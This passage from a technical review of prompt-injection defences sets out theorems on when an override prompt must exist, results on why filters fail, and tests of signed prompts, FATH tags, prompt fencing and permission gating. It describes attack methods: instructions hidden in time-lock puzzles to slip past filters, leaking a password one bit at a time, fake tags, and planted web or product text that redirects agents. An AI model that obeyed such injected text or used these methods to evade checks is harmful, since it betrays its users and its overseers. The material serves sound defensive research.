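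Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each token adds evidence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A token that adds 0.1 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.105. Odds of one in a million are −13.8 nats and even odds are zero, so at 0.1 nats per token the attacker needs 13.8/0.1 = 138 tokens to reach even odds.

| Starting odds | Evidence per token | Tokens to even odds | Tokens to a 99% chance |
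|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 0.1 nats | 138 | 184 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.1 nats | 276 | 322 |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 0.01 nats | 1,382 | 1,841 |

Making the unwanted behaviour a million times rarer only doubles the length of the injection an attacker needs, while cutting the evidence per token to a tenth makes it ten times longer. If this picture is roughly right, training a model to give less weight to untrusted text protects better against long injections than training that only makes overrides rare.

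The example also assumes that the total evidence can grow without limit. Suppose instead that the first token adds 0.1 nats and each later token adds 1% less than the one before. The total cannot exceed 0.1/0.01 = 10 nats, so the odds stay below about 1 in 45 however much the attacker writes.

### When a long enough prompt must exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this argument. They score every sentence for some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as

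P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. Their first theorem has three conditions:

- The share α is greater than zero.
- P₋ behaves badly after every prompt, with an expected score of at most γ, a negative number.
- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. In a text of any length drawn from P₋, the next sentence adds more than β nats of evidence for P₋ on average, where β is a fixed positive number.

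Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The proof considers prompts drawn from P₋ itself. Their evidence for P₋ averages more than β nats per sentence, so at least one prompt must reach that average. Once its evidence outweighs the small starting share, the model continues almost exactly as P₋ would.

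In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. For Llama 2 13B chat, the estimates implied about three sentences, close to the length at which the model began to behave badly. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so the researchers approximated it with a copy fine-tuned to behave badly.

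The developer gains little protection by sampling *n* replies and sending the best-behaved one, because this raises the bound by only log(*n*)/β sentences. For 1,000 replies, that is 6.9/β, or at most 1.4 sentences at the estimated values of β.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires more than their summary of it suggests, which is that it covers any behaviour with a non-zero probability. For example, if a model ignores its context and each sentence it produces independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, no prompt can make bad sentences more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because a run of *n* bad sentences has probability 10^(−6*n*), so no component that keeps behaving badly can have a fixed share α. Real models respond to context, which makes the theorem's assumptions more plausible for them, but how well the assumptions fit a particular model is an empirical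 question.

The experiments also suggest that safety training raises β. The estimated value was about five times larger for a model trained on human feedback than for a pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, so that each sentence of an attack carries more evidence. By their formula, a fivefold rise in β would cancel the benefit of training unless log(1/α) also rose about fivefold.

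### Adding a fixed system prompt

The first theorem starts from an empty context, whereas a prompt injection has to overcome instructions that are already there. A second theorem covers a fixed prompt *s₀* and adds, with probability 1 − δ over the choice of *s₀*, about

(β′/β)|*s₀*| + (σ/β)√(|*s₀*|/δ) + 1

sentences to the length of the attack. Here |*s₀*| is the length of the fixed prompt in sentences, β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that each of its sentences gives for good behaviour, and σ limits how much the evidence varies. With the values that Wolf and colleagues measured for one behaviour (β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50), a 20-sentence system prompt and δ = 0.1 add about 36 sentences. In their experiment, a default system prompt delayed the change in behaviour by only about one sentence.

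This theorem needs stronger assumptions. The two components must remain distinguishable after any text that ends in a badly behaved sentence, and P₋ must always be more likely than P₊ to produce such a sentence. The fixed prompt must also be a random sample from P₊. A system prompt that a developer writes deliberately isn't such a sample, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an override exists for any particular system prompt.

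### Prompting as a control problem

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how an input can steer a system towards a desired state, to language models. It treats the model and some fixed text as the system, and the tokens somebody else adds as the control input. An output is reachable with *k* tokens if some control input of at most *k* tokens makes the model produce it.

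Their theorem gives a condition under which an output is unreachable. It applies to a single attention layer. The desired output of the layer is unreachable with *k* control tokens if, at any position *i* in the fixed text,

‖Y⊥,ᵢ‖ > *k*γᵢ.

The left side is computed from the fixed text alone, and measures how much of the layer's output points away from the desired output. On the right, γᵢ (unrelated to the γ above) limits how much one control token can contribute:

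γᵢ = (e^*a* / *g*ᵢ) σ_v M_u, with *a* = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key.

The three σ values are the largest factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector, and d_key is the length of the key vectors. M_u and M_x are the largest sizes of a control token's embedding and a fixed token's embedding. The term *g*ᵢ is the sum of the unnormalised attention weights that position *i* gives to the fixed text. More fixed text increases *g*ᵢ, so, all else equal, each control token has less influence.

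If the left side is 12 and γᵢ is 0.5, no control text of up to 23 tokens can produce the output. At 24 tokens the condition no longer rules the output out, but it may still be unreachable. The theorem therefore constrains only short attacks. It also doesn't apply directly to a full model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

Bhargava and colleagues then searched for control texts of up to ten tokens on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The fixed text was an excerpt of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, and the target was a single next token. They reached the token that actually came next in the excerpt over 97% of the time, and the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the full range of likelihoods, they reached 46% of them on Falcon-7b. A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, so the true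 shares could be higher.

Adding at most four control tokens sometimes made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely. Among the tokens the search reached, initially unlikely ones needed about as many control tokens as initially likely ones. In the Bayesian example, rarer behaviours need longer prompts because every token adds the same amount of evidence, but a search can pick tokens that add far more. Going from one in a million to even odds in four tokens takes about 3.5 nats of evidence per token.

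These tests don't measure prompt injection, though. The control text came before the fixed text, while an injection usually comes after the system prompt. The fixed text was an encyclopaedia excerpt without instructions. The tests also only tried to make the model produce one token, which is much easier than making it carry out a task.

### How much output each token controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how long a reply an attacker can dictate word for word. In his main experiments, the attacker directly changes a model's activations, here the embeddings of its input tokens. The result follows a simple law:

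t_max = κ*a*,

where *a* is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls and t_max is the longest reply the attacker can force half the time. Fort predicted this relationship by comparing the number of bits the attacker controls with the number needed to specify the reply, then checked it by experiment. It is an empirical law, not a theorem. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, κ ranged from 24 to 128, so controlling one token's activations dictated dozens of output tokens.

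An attacker who can only write text has far less control. On a model with 70 million parameters, forcing one chosen output token took about 12 attack tokens, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. Fort puts the average at about eight attack tokens per output token. If this held for longer replies, forcing 100 tokens would take about 830 attack tokens, but he tested text attacks only up to four output tokens. His targets were also random tokens, and a sensible sentence should be easier to force. Most attackers don't need exact wording either.

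The number of possible injections limits how many replies an attacker can reach. If the surrounding text is fixed and the model always picks the most likely token, each injection leads to one reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token injections and 50,000¹¹ possible eleven-token replies, so those injections can reach at most one in 50,000 of those replies. This doesn't protect an application, because many different replies may serve the attacker, who needs to reach only one.

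### From a theorem to a working attack

None of these results shows how much searching it takes to find an override on a current system. The proof by Wolf and colleagues suggests training a badly behaved copy of the model and sampling prompts from it, which worked on Llama 2. But an attacker may not be able to build a good copy of a closed model, and black-box searches on the most robust recent models often fail even after hundreds of attempts.

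The prompt also has to fit in the model's context window. In the Bayesian example, evidence of 0.00001 nats per token would require a prompt of about 1.4 million tokens, more than a one-million-token window can hold. Wolf and colleagues note that their definitions also work with a finite window, but the prompt length their formula gives must then fit within it.

A bigger difficulty is that the theorem allows any text as the prompt, while an indirect attacker controls only the text of a web page or email within it, and a filter like StruQ's removes reserved markers from that text. The relevant β is the evidence such text can provide when it is labeled as data. If a model had learned not to let this text affect which instructions it follows, that β would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem doesn't rule out such a model, although the searches on StruQ and SecAlign suggest that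 current training doesn't produce one.

The theorems also don't support choosing a safe length limit. A developer needs a length below which no attack works, and only the theorem by Bhargava and colleagues provides one, for a single layer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might serve as a guardrail in theory, since better-aligned models need longer attacks. But their formula gives a length at which some attack works, and a much shorter attack may exist.

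### Can a filter close the gap?

If the model can't guarantee the boundary, a developer might put a filter in front of it. According to Becker, a filter weaker than the model will miss attacks that only the model can interpret, and a filter as capable as the model is vulnerable to the same attacks.

The second half of the dilemma is less conclusive than the first. A filter has a narrower task than the model, and an attacker has to find text that gets past the filter and still works on the model. A filter can make such text harder to find, as the detector in the *BrowseSafe++* tests did, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

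In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that even an ideal filter has limits. They first apply Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory. A cautious filter could also reject every program it can't verify, but it would block many harmless ones.

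Their own theorem covers outputs of limited length. It mainly assumes that the model can apply any text transformation the user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. A filter without information about which codes the user knows must then allow every output or none. The proof takes any allowed reply, such as "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday", and any forbidden one. The user may have given the model a code in which the first stands for the second, so the filter would have to forbid the first as well.

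A model restricted to two possible replies can still leak a secret. A user can ask it to answer "yes" if the first bit of a password is 1 and "no" if it is 0, then repeat the request for each remaining bit. A 16-character password at 8 bits per character takes 128 requests, and every reply is harmless by itself.

The result is strongest when the filter sees only the output. A filter that also sees the request may detect the instructions for the code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover this case. The argument is also weaker for actions. A bank transfer has to name a real account in a format the bank's software accepts, so the attacker can't hide the destination in a code that only they can read. But they may still divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless.

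### Instructions that a fast filter can't read

The first half of Becker's dilemma has a precise counterpart in cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the result of the last, so extra computers don't speed up the solution.

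The attack hides such a puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model that writes innocent prompts often has several plausible next words and chooses among them at random. The attacker uses the bits of the puzzle to make these choices instead. The model under attack recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time and can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

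Informally, the first theorem states that for any generator of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a model and an attacker with this property. Ball and colleagues extend it to stronger filters and other kinds:

| Theorem | What the filter does | Main assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks prompts | time-lock puzzles exist | those much faster than the model |
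| 2 | checks prompts | one-way functions exist, and the attacker and model share a secret key | all that run in polynomial time |
| 3 | checks prompts | public-key encryption exists, and the model has a public key | all that run in polynomial time |
| 4 | checks outputs | time-lock puzzles exist | all efficient ones, even if slower than the model |
| 5 | rewrites prompts | a text watermark survives the filter's edits | efficient ones limited to those edits |

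One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An algorithm is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The fourth theorem also depends on a specially constructed standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access.

Ball and colleagues' theorems show that no efficient filter works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. To prove the theorems about prompt filters, they construct a particular model that decodes the hidden instructions, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The result matters for a company that buys a closed model from a supplier it doesn't trust. An outsider attacking an ordinary model can't choose how it was built, so they have to find a code that the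 model can already read and the filter can't.

They reply that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. A milder version of the attack on language models needs no special construction. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a code interpreter can decode an encrypted request that a simple filter can't read.

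### Inputs that ordinary software can check

These limits apply to filters that must judge what free text means. Many applications don't need free text from strangers, and ordinary software can check a narrow input without interpreting its meaning. Suppose a parcel-tracking assistant accepts only an eight-digit order number and one of five questions from a menu. A few lines of code can reject everything else. The software then looks up the order and gives the model only the question and one of twelve delivery statuses.

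The model can now receive just 60 different inputs. If it runs deterministically, the developer can try all 60 and read every reply, which gives a guarantee that testing only a sample of attacks cannot. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the provider approves every input and output in advance, and the model works as a large lookup table. They warn that checking all combinations can take an unreasonable amount of work and that the restriction makes the model less useful.

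Checking outputs in the same way limits the damage but doesn't make the answers correct. Software can reject any output from a spam filter other than "spam" or "legitimate", but a spammer may still get the model to choose the wrong label.

The guarantee is also lost if even one field accepts free text, such as a delivery note. An assistant that summarises email has to read whatever strangers write. Software can check the format of the sender's address and the length of the message, but it can't verify that the message contains no instruction the model will follow.

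## Signed and fenced prompts

Ordinary software can verify who wrote a text and whether anyone has changed it since, even where it can't judge what the text means. Several designs use this to build trusted prompts, but they all leave part of the work to the model.

### What a digital signature guarantees

To sign texts, an author first generates two linked keys, which are long numbers. The author keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a short value, the signature, from the text. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes even one character, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature for the changed text without the private key.

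A valid signature therefore guarantees that the key's holder signed exactly this text. An attacker gains nothing from longer injections or a few hundred more attempts. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Ed25519, a common signature scheme, on lists of requirements that AI agents pass to one another. The signature check rejected all 900 lists with one byte changed and all 600 signed with the wrong agent's key.

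A signature doesn't guarantee that the text is true, safe or recent. If a manager signs an order to refund a customer $50, an attacker who copies the order can submit it again next week, and the signature will still be valid. The security company Keyfactor warns of such replay attacks on signed prompts. The usual remedy is to sign a number used only once (a nonce) along with the text, and to refuse any number that has appeared before.

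HMAC is a related method that uses one secret key to create and check the code attached to a text. It works well when a single program both creates and checks the codes. But anyone who can check a code can also create one, so the code can't show which of several key holders wrote the text.

### Signed-Prompt: secret words for commands

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaces a sensitive command with a secret expression. Despite its name, it doesn't use digital signatures. When an authorised user asks an assistant to delete a file, a program called the encoder replaces "delete" with a made-up word that rarely occurs in natural language. A second model then translates the request into a command for ordinary software. Suo adjusts this model to translate the made-up word into the real deletion command, and the ordinary word "delete" into a command that only produces an error. Emails and web pages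 don't go through the encoder, so an injected request to delete something should produce the error.

Suo built the second model in two ways, by giving GPT-4 instructions and by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a small open model. The test used four groups of deletion requests:

| Type of request | Users' commands carried out, GPT-4 | Users' commands carried out, ChatGLM-6B | Attackers' success, both models |
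|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 86.67% | 0% |
| In several languages | 100% | 73.34% | 0% |
| In varied wording | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Implied | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Suo gives no sample sizes. The percentages would fit groups of 15 or 30 requests, since 13 of 15 is 86.67% and 11 of 15 is 73.33%. If the attackers also made 15 requests per group, their 60 failed attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%.

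The attackers in this test only submitted ordinary requests without the secret word. They didn't try to learn the word, or to make the model output the real deletion command in some other way. The zeros show that the two models had learned the translation, but they don't measure how well the models would resist an attacker who knew the design.

### Why the secret word is a password

The secret word is closer to a password than to a signature because it stays the same whatever the request says. A signature on "delete this file" is valid only for that text. But someone who sees one request containing the secret word can use the word in new requests, or change "this file" to "every file" without making the request invalid.

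Checking a signature requires only the public key, but the model needs the secret word itself in its prompt or weights, so an attacker can try to extract it. Guessing is a smaller risk. The word in Suo's test has six letters, so there are about 309 million combinations, and 320 random guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

If the word leaks, an attacker can put it in an email, and the model has no other way to tell the attacker's command from the user's. Suo acknowledges this and suggests giving each user a separate set of words, which would limit the damage to one account. After a leak, the developer would have to replace the word, which is easy if it is in a prompt but requires more training if the model learned it by fine-tuning.

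An attacker may not need the password if the model decides whether it is correct. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) examines prompts from Tensor Trust, a game in which players guard an account with a password that the model must check. It describes 43 prompts under which the model accepts the right password and refuses a wrong guess, but also accepts a message that only claims to contain the right password. Ordinary software that compared the message with the password would have refused it.

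Later designs train the key into the model more thoroughly. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) trains a model to be useful only when a key is present, and calls this access control, not cryptographic secrecy. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a secret token selects which adapter (a small set of added weights) handles a request. The researchers tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary at the start of the prompt, and only the key selected the adapter that reveals private data. This test is much stronger than Suo's because it covers every token in that position, but it only shows which adapter answers, not whether that adapter will follow an instruction injected later in the prompt.

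### FATH: new tags for every request

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates new tags for each request instead of using a permanent password. The application uses HMAC to make five unpredictable tags. Two of them mark the user's instruction and the outside text in the prompt. In the reply, the other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answer to anything else.

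Defenders usually instruct the model to ignore instructions in the outside text, but an attacker can counter this by telling the model to ignore the defence. With FATH, the model answers every instruction but sorts the answers by source. Ordinary code then finds the tag for the user's answer and discards everything outside it.

FATH uses HMAC only to make tags that an outsider can't predict, though HMAC can normally prove that a text hasn't changed. No software checks the tags to establish where an instruction came from. The model still has to decide which answer belongs in which section, and an attacker can try to influence that decision without learning the tags.

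Wang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the design. The attacker added fake tags and asked the model to put the injected answer in the authorised section. Each cell in the table is the attack success rate (ASR) over 100 examples:

| Attacker's goal | Llama 3 8B, no defence | Llama 3 8B, FATH | GPT-3.5, no defence | GPT-3.5, FATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return a web link | 60% | 26% | 61% | 0% |
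| Answer another question | 98% | 34% | 70% | 0% |
| Do a classification task | 72% | 31% | 84% | 0% |

With FATH, the attack never succeeded against either model on the 510 InjecAgent cases. But the defence made the answers worse when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate both models' answers out of 10, and with FATH the average fell from 8.31 to 6.73 for Llama and from 7.94 to 6.91 for GPT-3.5.

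Most of the protection seems to have come from the instructions. On GPT-3.5, removing the tags raised the success rate of the adaptive attack from 0% to between 6% and 18%, depending on the goal. Removing the instructions about sorting the answers raised it to between 34% and 56%.

Wang and colleagues also gave an attacker access to Llama's weights. A gradient search succeeded in 70% of cases without a defence and in none with FATH. This is weak evidence of robustness, since handwritten attacks had succeeded in 26–34% of cases against the same defended model. The attacker had optimised for a reply containing particular tags, but those tags changed when the attack was run. A better search would have optimised for getting the injected answer into the authorised section, whatever its tag.

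### Prompt Fencing: a signed label on every segment

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real digital signatures. The application divides the prompt into segments and puts each one inside a fence, a pair of tags with a label. The label gives the type of text (instructions, content or data) and a rating of trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It can also give the source and the time. If C is the text and M is the label, the signature is

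signature = Sign(private key, hash(C followed by M)),

where the hash is a short fingerprint of the combined text. Because the signature covers both parts, nobody can change the text or move the label to a different text without failing the check.

A program called the security gateway uses the public key to verify each segment's signature before the prompt reaches the model. It rejects the whole prompt if any segment fails. Otherwise, it may remove the signatures, since the model can't verify them. The model must then follow only the instructions in segments labeled as trusted.

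The application also signs text from strangers, so a hostile restaurant review gets a valid signature with the label "untrusted". A valid signature means the application gave this label to this text, not that the text is safe. If a developer mistakenly labels a stranger's web page as trusted instructions, the gateway will approve it.

Peh tested one forgery, in which the attacker's text closed the untrusted fence and opened a fake trusted one with an invented signature. The gateway rejected it. One test is enough to show that the code works in this case, and the general guarantee comes from the mathematics of the signature. The fake closing tag should also have made the original untrusted fence fail verification, because it cut short the text that fence's signature covers.

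StruQ's filter gives a similar guarantee against forged boundaries without cryptography. A single application that labels text and immediately sends it to a model may not need more. Signatures help when text passes through databases or other services before reaching the model. Peh suggests signing documents when they enter such a system, so the gateway can later detect a changed label.

Signatures don't show whether an old prompt has replaced a newer one. A fence can include a timestamp, but Peh's verification procedure doesn't check how old the fence is. Someone with access to the database could restore last month's system prompt with its original signature, and the gateway would accept it unless the developer had added a check on age or version.

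### What Peh's experiment measured

Peh tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025. They had to rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5, and half of the reviews contained an injection that pretended the review had ended and asked for a rating of 100. Each model received 50 injected reviews in each of three runs:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no fences | Attacks that succeeded, fences and instructions |
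|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Total | 260 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The signing and checking added only 2.24 milliseconds to a request that took about five seconds.

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 300 attempts succeeded. If it were 1%, all 300 would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same set of attacks. The design suggests that the runs reused the same 50 injected reviews, which would make the bound less certain. If each review always produced the same result, the test would contain only 50 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 6%.

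The 300 attempts do not set an upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who searches against the fence and learns from each failure. Spotlighting, which also combines delimiters with a warning, did badly against this kind of search in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

The experiment also can't show that the signatures caused the improvement. Current models haven't been trained to recognise these fences, so Peh simulated this by adding six rules to the prompt, telling the model to follow only trusted segments and never to treat untrusted text as instructions. The unfenced version had neither the fences nor the rules. A third version, with the same rules but unsigned tags, would have isolated the effect of the signatures. It would probably have done as well as the signed version, because the model never checks the signatures and these injections didn't try to forge a fence.

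The rules may account for much of the result. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested a single sentence telling models to treat the user message as data. The effect varied by model, and in some cases the sentence stopped a plain injection but not one that imitated a new conversation turn.

Peh acknowledges that the experiment is a proof of concept with two types of attack, and that simulating the ability with instructions isn't equivalent to training a model to have it. But the paper also describes the combination of gateway and model as "complete protection". The gateway can guarantee protection against forged fences, but the evidence about the model is limited to the 300 injections.

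### Signing a mistake

More recent designs apply signatures to other parts of an agent system. *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that verifies signed text against a list of trusted keys before the text enters the context. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) describes a design that also signs the prompts agents derive from earlier ones and combines the signatures with enforced permissions.

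Chen and colleagues provide the most useful test, because they measure the effect of the signature separately. In their system, one agent reads a user's request and writes a list of requirements, each with a quotation from the request and a condition that ordinary code can check. Other agents propose parts of a decision, and a final agent combines them. The code signs the list and later checks the decision against it. If the decision breaks a condition, the final agent gets one chance to repair it before the system refuses to act.

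The researchers ran 48 tasks with Qwen3-8B, once with an unsigned list and once with a signed one. The table gives the share of tasks in which the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement:

| Attack | Unsigned list | Signed list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Someone changes the list on its way between agents | 79.2% | 0% |
| A tool result falsely reports a revised requirement | 14.6% | 14.6% |
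| A tool result tells the final agent that the requirement is optional | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The signature stopped the attack that changed the list, but the system refused to act in 47 of the 48 cases instead of completing the task. The signature didn't help against false tool results, because they left the signed list unchanged. The code that checked decisions did help. Without the list and its check, false reports of revised requirements led to bad decisions in 64.6% of tasks.

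The 14.6% rate of bad decisions without an attack comes from mistakes made before signing. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the system never carried out a bad decision. An attacker can also cause mistakes before signing by injecting one line where it can affect the agent writing the list. This raised the rate of bad decisions with signed lists from 14.6% to 37.5% on Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% on gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% on gemma-4-12b. All 129 lists signed under this attack had valid signatures.

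Chen and colleagues then tried checking the lists before signing. Their checks blocked every bad decision caused by the injected lines, but also blocked 45.8% of harmless requests on Qwen3-8B, 11.1% on gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% on gemma-4-12b. These results are a best case, because they took the word lists for the checks from the same fixed attack templates.

### Authenticity and obedience

Authenticity means that a text came from its stated author and hasn't changed. The gateway can verify this before the model runs. Obedience means that the model follows the trusted instructions even when its context contains other text. This depends on how the model responds to the whole input, including any text that is unsigned or signed as untrusted.

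An injection can meet Becker's definition even when the trusted instructions have a valid signature, because the signature proves that the instructions reached the model unchanged, not that they affected the reply.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed records of a user's request, the shopping cart and the payment. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) put misleading text in product descriptions, which the merchant controls. In one attack, a false claim about stock or a product's lineage led an agent using a Gemini Flash-Lite model to buy a more expensive item in 73.3% of cases, and the purchase still passed every signature check. The signatures correctly showed what the agent had bought and who had approved each record, but they couldn't show that the agent had chosen what the user wanted.

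Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, found a similar limit with permission tokens. A program outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached the model. But a requester with a valid token got files within the token's scope deleted in 31 of 42 trials. Leong presents the 750 rejections as a test that the code works, not as an estimate of how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

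A developer could avoid the problem by letting only text signed by trusted authors into the context. This might suit an agent that reads only internal company documents, but not an assistant that reads email from strangers. Requiring strangers to sign their email wouldn't help much, because an attacker can sign a hostile email with their own key, and the valid signature will just identify them as its author.

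### Could a model learn to respect the fences?

Peh replies that future models could be trained to read fences without the added rules. Training would include fenced prompts and penalise models for following untrusted text. Peh also suggests changing the attention mechanism to give less weight to segments with a low trust rating.

StruQ and SecAlign make this plausible for ordinary injections, but searched attacks broke both without forging a marker. Signing the markers wouldn't have stopped those attacks, so better results would have to come from the new training.

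Training could also make a gateway failure more harmful. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that instruction tuning increases the authority of reserved markers, and that a forged marker can inherit that authority. A model trained to rely on fences may likewise be easier to mislead with a forged fence that a faulty gateway lets through.

A convincing test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and attacks, one with fence labels and one without, and give both the same rules at test time. The test could use plain tags, because a working gateway would already have removed any forged fences. It should also put identical commands in trusted and untrusted segments, written in styles that the training didn't include. If the model has learned to read the label, it should follow the command in the trusted segment and treat it as material in the untrusted one. Changing the label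 will have little effect if the model relies on style.

An adaptive attacker would then search against each copy separately, with the same number of attempts and the same limits on injection length. The fenced copy's attack success rate (ASR) would need to be much lower and stay low as the budget grew. Testing only the injections Peh used couldn't show this, because the added rules already reduced their success to zero.

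The scoring should also distinguish a model that handles untrusted text properly from one that skips suspicious sentences. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) includes a task that does this. The model is asked to list the universities mentioned in a text, where the researchers have inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. The model should include Stanford in the list without answering the question. If it answers "California", it has followed the inserted question, and if it omits Stanford, it has skipped the sentence.

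## Permissions and data flow enforced outside the model

Signatures and fences leave the model to decide whose instructions to follow. Other designs assume that an attacker will sometimes override the model, so they use ordinary software to decide which of its proposed actions to carry out. If an overridden model proposes sending a harmful email, the software can block it.

We can test all of these designs with the same example. Dana asks her assistant to look up a delivery date on a supplier's web page, add it to the quarterly report, and email the report to her colleague Ravi. Someone has planted text on the page telling the assistant to email the report to an outside address. Suppose that any model that reads this text obeys it.

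### Permissions attached to a request

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) attaches the assistant's current permissions to each request. These can depend, for example, on whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes. They can be a numbered level, a yes or no for each API call, or a graph of which calls may follow which. The model proposes calls, and the server compares each one with the permissions before running it. If a call exceeds them, the server can refuse it or ask the user for further verification.

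To detect tampering, the server checks that the public key in the block matches the private key it holds for those permissions. If the server checked nothing else, someone who could alter the request might replace both the permissions and the public key. Signing the permissions would prevent this.

In one of Chan's examples, a user asks for a sandwich recipe from a cooking website, where planted text tells the model to email out the user's password. The server lets the model fetch the page, which needs only a low permission level, but refuses to let it send email, which needs a higher one, however persuasive the planted text is.

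Dana's case is harder because she did ask for an email. The server has to permit the email call, and if the permission covers only the type of call, the report could also go to the outside address. Chan acknowledges that the design can't prevent harmful actions that fall within the permissions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that allow or block email as a whole. To keep the report from going to the wrong person, the permission would have to limit the recipient to Ravi, or the server would have to ask Dana to confirm the address.

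### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent often turns one request into several prompts. Dana's request might become one prompt to fetch the page, another to edit the report and a third to send it. In the design from *Protecting Context and Prompts*, each derived prompt carries its parent's signature, the user's original request, a policy and a signature of its own. A checkpoint at each tool verifies the signature and enforces the policy.

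The policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as "read only". When the agent derives a new prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

allowed = allowed by parent ∩ allowed by tool ∩ allowed by organisation

denied = denied by parent ∪ denied by tool ∪ denied by organisation

It also keeps the restrictions from all three. Suppose Dana's policy allows email to Ravi and Omar, the email tool allows any address, and the company allows this report to go only to Ravi and Mei. Email sent under the derived prompt can then go only to Ravi, and the checkpoint refuses the outside address.

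The paper proves four theorems about these policies:

1. Permissions never grow from one prompt to the next.
2. If one prompt denies a resource, every prompt derived from it does too.
3. No chain of derived prompts can exceed a set length.
4. If the user's original prompt denies a resource, no later prompt can access it.

The theorems follow almost directly from the rules. An intersection can't add a permission, a union can't remove a denial, and the checkpoint rejects any chain that is too long. The fourth theorem is the second applied to the original prompt. All four are useful because they hold whatever the model writes, but they don't establish that the original policy was right. If Dana's policy, the tool and the company all allow email to anyone, the report can go to the outside address while all four theorems still hold.

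A hash chain protects the record of earlier steps. After each step, the software computes

H_{n+1} = SHA256(H_n ‖ σ ‖ result),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, σ is the signature on the request that authorised the step, and ‖ joins the pieces. Changing an old result would change its hash and all the later ones, so the software would detect it. But the hash chain doesn't help Dana, because the planted text was already on the page when the web tool fetched it. The chain only shows that nobody has changed the page's text since.

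### The 100% detection claim

*Protecting Context and Prompts* reports 100% detection, with no false positives, of attacks in six categories that it calls exhaustive. It lists 24 attack variants. These are not a random sample of possible attacks, since the paper pairs each category with a defence designed to stop it. It also doesn't report a search for new attacks against the complete system. Even if the sample were random, detecting all 24 would be compatible with missing about 12% of possible attacks.

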